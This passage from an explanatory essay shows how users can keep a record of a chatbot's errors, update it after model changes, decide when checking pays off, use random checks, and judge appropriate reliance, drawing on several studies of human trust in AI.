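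A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 30 checks with no errors, the estimated error rate is 1/32, or about 3%, but an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time would still get 30 answers right in a row about 4% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/n, which here is 10%. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, advises first asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. The programmer's checks may also miss errors, and if they catch only 80%, the upper bound rises to 12.5%.

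### After an update

When the model changes, the old record becomes less relevant, but it is rarely worthless. The programmer can keep a share w of its weight:

estimated error rate = (w × e + 1) / (w × n + 2)

With w at 30%, the earlier record of one error in 20 gives 1.3/8, or about 16%. The table shows how other values change the estimate, and what happens after 20 more checks:

| Old evidence kept | Estimate right after the update | After 20 new checks with 1 error | After 20 new checks with 4 errors |
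|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 70% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 22.7% |

If the new model is as good as the old one, discounting the old record to 30% of its weight makes the estimate only about one percentage point too pessimistic after 20 checks. If the new model is wrong 20% of the time, discounting brings the estimate much closer to the truth. Discounting matters even more when the record is long. Even at 30% weight, 200 old checks count as 60, so 20 new ones will change the estimate slowly.

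The estimate rises from 9% to 16% because there is less evidence to move it away from the starting assumption of a 50% error rate. The rise is not evidence that the new model is worse. A starting assumption of 50% is too pessimistic for most things people ask a current assistant. A user who expects about one error in ten can replace the 1 and 2 in the formula with 1 and 10. The same discount then raises the estimate only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

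No formula gives the right value of w. A minor change to the system prompt might justify keeping 70% of the old record, and a completely new model 30% or less. Rerunning a fixed set of, say, 30 questions with known answers can make the choice less of a guess. The questions whose results changed matter more than the total score. If the new model fixes one old error and makes four new ones, the difference could easily be chance. If it fixes one and makes eight new ones, the difference probably isn't chance, and the programmer should keep very little of the old record.

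Asking each question three times helps separate a change in the model from ordinary variation. The programmer should also run the questions with memory off, so that stored corrections don't make the new model look better than it is. Even a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of up to 10% on similar questions, by the rule of three.

### When to check an answer

Checking is worthwhile when

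error rate × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose the programmer wants a quick chart for personal use. A wrong function name would waste five minutes, and looking up the right one takes two. With an error rate of 9%, the expected loss from skipping the lookup is less than half a minute, so it makes sense to run the code and see whether it crashes.

Now suppose the code decides which machine parts pass a safety inspection. An undetected error would waste 40 hours of work, and a careful check takes half an hour. At the same error rate, the expected loss is 3.6 hours, so the programmer should check. The break-even error rate, which is the time a check takes divided by the time an error wastes, is 1.25% here, compared with 40% for the quick chart. It would take 79 checks without an error to bring the estimate below 1.25%.

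In both cases the decision is the same whether the estimate is 9% or 16%, so the choice of discount doesn't matter. It does matter near the break-even point. If a check takes six minutes and an error wastes 50, the break-even rate is 12%. Keeping 70% of the old record gives an estimate of 10.6%, which is too low to justify a check, while keeping 30% gives 16.3%, which is high enough. When the decision is that close, though, the wrong choice wastes little time on average.

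*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI agents that pass work to one another, derives a rule for choosing between a quick check and a deeper one. The deeper check is worthwhile if the extra effort is less than the loss from an error, times the chance that there is one, times the extra share of errors that the check detects. If a half-hour review catches 60% of errors and a three-hour recalculation catches 90%, the extra 2.5 hours would save the programmer only about 1.1 hours on average. If an error wasted 400 hours instead of 40, the recalculation would be worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also includes the work of redoing a task after a check finds an error, which makes checking slightly less worthwhile.

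*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users who follow a similar method. They read a mixture of real human and ChatGPT answers and keep a separate Beta estimate for each subject and type of source. They use that estimate, the stakes and their remaining energy to decide whether to check an answer. A checked answer counts fully in the record, and an unchecked one counts 30%. The simulated users checked 34.5% of answers, and in medicine and finance the rate at which they accepted false ones fell from 17.1% to 12.2%. Without an energy limit, they checked 70.2%, and the rate fell to 5.1%.

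Most of the benefit came from checking when the stakes were high. Users who did this without learning from experience still got the rate down to 13.3%, so the records lowered it by about one more percentage point. The simulation assumed how often each type of source was right, and that a user's check was correct 80% of the time. It shows that the method can work under those assumptions, but real people may behave differently.

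### Why some checks should be random

Some people check an answer when it looks wrong. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 11% mentioned checking answers that looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers point out that such users may miss errors that are hard to spot.

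Checking only the answers that look suspicious also distorts the record. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Eight of the wrong answers look suspicious, and so do four of the right ones. A user who checks only those 12 finds eight errors. The user would estimate an error rate of 8% by assuming the other 88 answers are right, or 67% by counting only the checked answers, while the true rate is 20%.

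Random checks fix this. If the user also checks 22 of the 88 unsuspicious answers at random, about three will be wrong. Since that is a quarter of them, there are probably about 12 errors among all 88. Adding the eight obvious errors gives a total of about 20. The choice has to be random, for example by rolling a die for each answer and checking those that get a six, because people tend to pick answers that are easy to check.

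Without random checks, a user may never discover that an assistant makes subtle mistakes. The programmer's record for bin widths, for example, could stay perfect for months because a bad choice doesn't crash the code. Users may also stop checking once they trust the answers, as some people told Kelley and colleagues they had. Their trust then rests on old evidence, and they are unlikely to notice if an update makes the assistant worse. *Missing data as data* illustrates the general point with crime figures. If nobody reports a burglary, that is much stronger evidence that none happened when 99% of residents have answered than when 10% have.

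### Which events should change the estimate

A correction or a promise can seem to call for more trust, but most such events affect only a small part of the record:

| Event | What to change | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant accepts a correction | Count the original error. Expect a better answer on that one point. | While the correction stays in the context |
| The product saves a memory | Expect fewer errors on that point, once a new conversation confirms it | While the note exists, remains true and reaches the context |
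| A team adds a shared note | The same, for everyone whose agents read the note | Until somebody changes the note or it becomes outdated |
| The provider updates the model | Discount the old record for every kind of task | Until new checks outweigh the old ones |
| The assistant apologises | Nothing | – |

A saved memory can justify a change to the record if the same mistake kept recurring. Suppose the programmer found ten errors in 100 function names, and three of them were scipy.histogram. If tests show that the memory prevents this mistake, the programmer can count those three answers as right, which lowers the estimated error rate from 10.8% to 7.8%. The other seven errors remain because the memory doesn't address them. If the memory later disappears, the programmer should count the three as errors again.

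### What counts as appropriate reliance

Many studies call reliance appropriate if people accept advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. By that standard, someone who accepts a tip from a source that is right 99% of the time has relied too much whenever the tip turns out to be wrong, even if accepting it was sensible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition that avoids this. They look only at cases where the person and the AI would have given different answers, and define the reliance level as

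γ = Pr(the person chooses the AI's answer | the two answers differ)

The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. A person over-relies on the AI if their γ is higher than this and under-relies on it if their γ is lower.

Relying on a chatbot the right amount overall doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose the programmer and the chatbot disagree on 20 questions with two possible answers, and the chatbot is right on 14. The programmer follows it 14 times, ten times when it is right and four times when it is wrong. The programmer ends up with 12 right answers, two fewer than from always following the chatbot. If the questions contained enough information to tell who was right, an ideal decision-maker would also have followed the chatbot 14 times, but got all 20 right. Guo and colleagues call this kind of shortfall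 discrimination loss, and separate it from the loss that comes from relying too much or too little overall.

Two other measures show that the programmer's main problem is giving up right answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which used an approach based on relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches to the AI's right answer, here 10 of 14, or 71%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who starts out right resists the AI's wrong answer, here 2 of 6, or 33%.

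A record of error rates mainly helps a user decide how much to trust the chatbot overall. It can show that the chatbot gets 9% of function names wrong, but the user still has to find out which ones.

### Aids that researchers have tested

Several tools are meant to help people tell good answers from bad ones, and the results have been mixed.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing people a model's uncertainty makes their answers more accurate. They gave 192 people hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some people also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. None of these displays made people's final answers more accurate. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing uncertainty for each step cut the share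 of answers for which people opened a linked source from 56% to 32%, possibly because they felt the answers had already been checked.

Confidence scores can also be misleading, and the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives one reason. But people can learn to allow for a misleading score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people predict whether an AI was right, using only its confidence score, and told them the result each time. Over 50 rounds with an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. The scores here separated right from wrong answers unusually well, so learning would probably take longer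 with a real chatbot.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people saw for themselves, affected trust much more than its confidence in each prediction. But a short run of experience can mislead. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions without telling them the true diagnoses. Their judgements didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, and the set of cases they happened to see explained more of the variation than what the researchers had told them about the system. The only information that reliably helped was a warning that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could change the AI's assessment. A note about a specific weakness, such as "often uses functions that SciPy has removed",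 may therefore be more useful than a percentage alone.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, this "cognitive forcing" helped, as did a second opinion, but showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. People who first had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, although participants found the prompt about changing a step more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, and using both prompts didn't help further. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks,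 the assumptions prompt was associated with lower accuracy than no prompt, so this is weak evidence for using it.

Explanations help most when people can check them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about helped them when the model was right but not when it was wrong. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that some aids have moved people from relying too much to relying too little.

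### Will anybody do this, and does the arithmetic hold?

Most people will not keep a written record. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said that checking defeats the purpose of a tool they use to save time. People may also overstate how much they check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey in which 38% said they always verified a chatbot's answers, but some of them also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries.

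Tasks with little at stake don't need a record, however, and for the rest a tally of the last 20 checks is enough. A team can automate part of the record by logging which of an agent's changes fail a test or need repair later. Employers can also change what they reward, since someone whose boss counts only finished reports has little reason to check them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which a different payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance.

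A more technical objection is that errors cluster. The formulas treat each answer as a separate draw, but one misunderstanding can spoil a conversation, and a server fault can affect many answers in the same week. Thirty right answers from three conversations are therefore weaker evidence than 30 from 30 conversations. If answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the 30 answers from three conversations are equivalent to only about eight independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 10% to about 31%. Spreading checks over different days and conversations reduces the problem.

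A cluster of errors can also be a warning. If an assistant is normally wrong 5% of the time, three or more errors in ten checks should happen only about 1% of the time. A user who sees this should rerun the test questions before attributing the errors to chance. If the cause was a temporary fault that the provider has fixed, the user can leave those errors out of the estimate for later answers.

The hardest objection is that many answers can't be checked. Nobody can rerun a career decision to see whether the chatbot's advice was right, though parts of such an answer may still be checkable. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated companies, recommends running the same input three times and checking that the cited passages exist, since both take almost no effort. If the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, they may share a mistake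 because they come from the same weights.

When users can't check a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question, they have no record to rely on, and a good record on function names is a poor substitute. Whether to act on an answer then depends on how bad it would be if the answer were wrong and whether the user could reverse the decision. It is safe to follow a chatbot's suggestion to talk to somebody in another profession on little evidence, but even a long record of correct answers about SciPy isn't enough reason to follow its suggestion to resign.
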